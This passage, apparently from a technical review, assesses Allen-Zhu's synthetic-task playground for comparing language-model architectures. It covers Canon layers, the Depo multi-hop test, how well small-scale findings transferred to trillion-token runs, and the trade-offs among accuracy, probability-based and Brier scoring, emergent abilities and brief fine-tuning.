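Allen-Zhu explains this by how models learn in stages. To follow one more link, a model's lower layers must keep information that was useless for shorter chains. He says that if researchers freeze a model that has mastered k − 1 links and train new layers on top to follow k, training fails completely. The lower layers have to keep changing while the upper ones learn, and he thinks Canon layers make this easier by linking each token directly to its neighbors. This also supports his advice to put reasoning examples into pretraining early.

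Depo measures how quickly a design learns the skill, since every model gets the same limited training. A low score doesn't mean that a design can't learn it. Allen-Zhu says that with unlimited data and time, the plain Transformer could reach a score similar to the Canon version's.

### The cost of a comparison

One run in the playground takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours. Training a model on a trillion tokens takes about 7,000 GPU-hours at 1.3 billion parameters and 40,000 at 8 billion, on faster chips. Allen-Zhu estimates the saving at a factor of 100 to 1,000 per run.

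The compute saved per comparison is smaller. Because results on hard tasks depend on luck, Allen-Zhu tests each design at four model sizes and three levels of difficulty, and for Depo he also tries four learning rates, which makes 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 runs. If every run took 128 hours, the maximum for his largest models, they would use about 6,100 GPU-hours, nearly as much as one 1.3B run on a trillion tokens. Most runs would take less time, and even the full total is much less than the compute needed to compare designs at 8 billion parameters, where each design needs at least two runs.

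### Did the small tasks predict the large runs?

A cheap test is useful only if its results carry over to real models. Allen-Zhu compared the playground's findings with his trillion-token runs, and most of those he could check held up:

| Finding in small models | Result on at least a trillion tokens of web text |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | Held in every matched comparison |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Held on the standard average at 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, but at 3 billion Mamba2 gained more than GDN |
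| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Held on the standard average |
| Linear models retrieve less reliably from the prompt | Held up to 8 billion parameters |
| Linear models learn to follow several links more slowly than Transformers | Could not be checked, because nearly all models were near chance |

At 8 billion parameters, the Canon version of the Transformer reached the plain version's final MMLU score with about 30% less training text. Allen-Zhu published the prediction in May 2025 and released the large Transformers that July.

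The GDN finding is weaker as a prediction because he added the small GDN experiments only after a conference had accepted the first version of the 2025 paper. It is unclear from the two papers whether he already had results from the large GDN models by then.

In the larger runs, Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU with Canon layers than without them throughout the second half of training. This contradicts the 2025 paper's claim that adding Canon layers never hurts.

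For two-hop reasoning, the gap in the last row matters most. Depo's main result is that designs differ greatly in how many links they learn to follow, and no result from a web-trained model has confirmed or refuted it. The successful predictions concern knowledge, common sense, and retrieval, so they don't test Depo's ranking, though they make it more plausible that the ranking would carry over as well.

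Even if the ranking is right, it applies to models trained on plentiful examples of the skill. Allen-Zhu acknowledges this when he describes the playground as a way to predict how designs will perform once training data improves. A design that learns fastest from billions of tokens of perfect examples might not learn fastest from the few in web text.

### Has anyone else checked?

Allen-Zhu designed the playground, the birth-year test, and nearly everything about Canon layers. He also ran all the experiments in the 2025 paper. This doesn't make the results wrong, but someone who designs both a method and its test can easily end up with a test that favors the method. For example, Canon layers mix each token with the three before it, which helps when a name is several tokens long.

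Two of his results count against such a simple explanation. In Depo2, each pair takes up 10 to 14 tokens, far more than a Canon layer covers. And when he put Canon layers only in the first block, where they could help assemble names from their pieces, most of the benefit disappeared.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Depo or of the birth-year test on his models. The nearest outside evidence comes from Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*. They added layers much like Canon layers at one of the four positions that Allen-Zhu uses. They then tested them on MAD, a set of artificial tasks by other researchers, and on web-trained models:

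| Measure | Plain Transformer | With short convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the artificial tasks | 70.9% | 79.3% |
| Recall of items of varying length | 29.8% | 50.5% |
| Benchmark average, 1.8 billion parameters | 58.35 | 58.94 |
| Benchmark average, 305 million parameters | 47.26 | 46.86 |

This is the pattern Allen-Zhu describes, with large differences on artificial tasks and tiny ones on benchmarks. The benchmark differences could easily be noise. When Sieberling and colleagues gave the plain Transformer a few more parameters, its average fell slightly at both sizes. But perplexity on web text improved with the added layers at both sizes, from 11.71 to 11.50 in the larger model, which suggests a small but real benefit.

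The study therefore supports using artificial tasks to compare designs, but it doesn't test whether models can follow several links. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments* doesn't test this either. It mainly examines whether Canon layers can replace position encoding in models with 4 million parameters.

### Probability instead of accuracy

An easier remedy is to keep the test but record the probability the model gives the right answer. Under accuracy scoring, a model that gives the right year a probability of 34%, just behind a wrong year at 35%, gets the same mark as one that gives it 1%.

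Scoring models by the probability they give the correct answer works well on many benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* replaced the usual scores with bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length. The paper then compared how widely models differ on a benchmark with how much a single model's score fluctuates during training. This signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming benchmark MBPP. For 90% of the benchmarks, small models' scores also better predicted which larger model would do best. The improvement was greatest on tasks that small models couldn't do at all.

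*DataDecide* (2025) reached a similar result using small training runs to predict the best pretraining data for larger ones. At most small scales, the probability assigned to the correct answer predicted the better data at least as well as any other measure. Accuracy tended to become the better predictor as the small runs approached the size of the large ones.

On a two-hop test, however, the probability of the correct answer can rise without the model getting any better at following the link. Suppose one model gives each of the three stated years a probability of 5%, and another gives each of them 30%. The second gives the right year six times as much probability, but only because it has learned that the answer is one of the stated years.

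The tester should therefore compare the right year with the two wrong ones. Balesni and colleagues made a similar comparison, between the loss on correct answers and the loss on shuffled ones. However, *DataDecide* found that measures that penalize probability on wrong answers behave much like accuracy, and so lose some of the advantage at small scale. Comparing the years isolates two-hop reasoning, but it may be less sensitive than measuring the probability of the right year alone.

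A simple calculation suggests how much a tester could still gain. Assume that a model's log-probabilities for the three years vary independently from question to question, with the same normal distribution, and that the right year gets a small bonus δ. Let σ be the standard deviation of the variation. The average margin between the right year and the mean of the other two is δ, with a standard deviation of σ√1.5 on a single question. Accuracy rises by about 0.28δ/σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. The number of questions needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation divided by the effect, so the margin needs

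1.5 / (0.47/0.28)² ≈ 54%

as many questions as accuracy does. In the earlier example, this would cut 10,000 questions to about 5,400. That is a useful saving, but not enough to make a test of 1,000 questions adequate.

The Brier score has a different flaw, since a model that guesses can improve its score by being less confident. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, counted as 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that gives each of three years a probability of one third scores (2/3)² + 2(1/3)² ≈ 0.67. A model that picks one of the years at random and gives it all the probability scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.33 on average. Both are right a third of the time and neither follows the link, but the first has half the Brier score of the second.

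### Are sudden improvements an illusion of the metric?

Whether a better metric can detect reasoning ability in models that score at chance depends partly on an older dispute about emergent abilities. Researchers described these abilities in 2022. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly above a certain size or amount of computation. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains, a model's probability of being right can improve smoothly while a pass-or-fail score hardly moves and then rises sharply.

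Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability 0.80, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 0.95, it does so 60% of the time. Raising the probability per token by less than a fifth therefore raises accuracy more than fivefold.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues didn't tell researchers to stop using such metrics. They argued that if an ability counts as emergent because nobody can predict it, a metric that makes it predictable removes the reason for calling it emergent.

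Not all jumps disappear under a smoother metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored saved checkpoints on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. Accuracy, the Brier score, and the probability of the correct choice all stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that smoother metrics remove only some jumps.

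The best evidence of a real jump in two-hop reasoning comes from Guo and colleagues' small transformer. Its training loss, which is a smooth measure, fell suddenly when the model began to follow the link. The ten-token effect also can't explain much of a jump, because a birth year is only a few tokens long. But Guo and colleagues trained their model on a single format, and a web-trained model might improve more gradually.

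The survey also describes the possibility that separate training runs of the same design fall into two groups, those that learn the skill and those that don't. In that case, the average over many runs improves smoothly even though no single run does. If two-hop reasoning works this way, one run of a design might score 33% and another close to 100% only because of luck. Researchers would then have to train several models of each design and report every score. Allen-Zhu's largest runs varied the learning rate but not the seed, so they give little information about this.

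If the jump is real, models have almost none of the skill beforehand, so a smoother metric can't detect it much earlier. Such a metric could still help with models like the 8B Transformers, which already have part of the skill.

### Easier questions and brief fine-tuning

Another way to get scores above chance is to make the test easier. A tester could remove two of the three chains, add them back one at a time, and record where each model starts to fail. Jin and colleagues' measure of reach, the longest chain a model can follow, works on the same principle.

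Tests can also be too easy to show differences between models. With 500 tokens of filler, all 24 of Allen-Zhu's trillion-token configurations scored at least 99.4% on a needle-in-a-haystack test, although some did far worse on one-hop birth years. The needle-in-a-haystack test didn't show this difference in retrieval because its "magic number" stands out from the text around it, whereas a birth year doesn't.

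The one-hop test showed this difference because its difficulty suited the models. But it measures retrieval, and an easier test always risks measuring a simpler skill than the intended one. If the prompt contains only one chain, for instance, a model could answer correctly by repeating the only year in the prompt.

Brief fine-tuning avoids this problem because the test can stay as hard as before. Every model gets the same small set of two-hop examples and then answers new questions. A model that was close to having the skill should need fewer examples. Jin and colleagues used this method to find the hidden difference between the two OLMo checkpoints.

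The score after fine-tuning measures what a model can quickly learn rather than what it can already do. It may also depend on the learning rate and the format of the examples, so a fair comparison would have to tune both for every model and test on formats absent from the examples. But Allen-Zhu objects to near-chance scores because they don't show which design would learn the skill best once it had examples, and fine-tuning measures something close to that.

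It could also test whether one of Depo's findings holds for web-trained models. Allen-Zhu has released Transformers with and without Canon layers, trained on the same text in the same order. If the layers help these models follow longer chains, the Canon versions should learn chains of a given length from fewer examples, or longer chains from the same number. Comparing Transformers with linear models would take much more compute, because the weights of his linear models aren't public and someone would have to retrain them.
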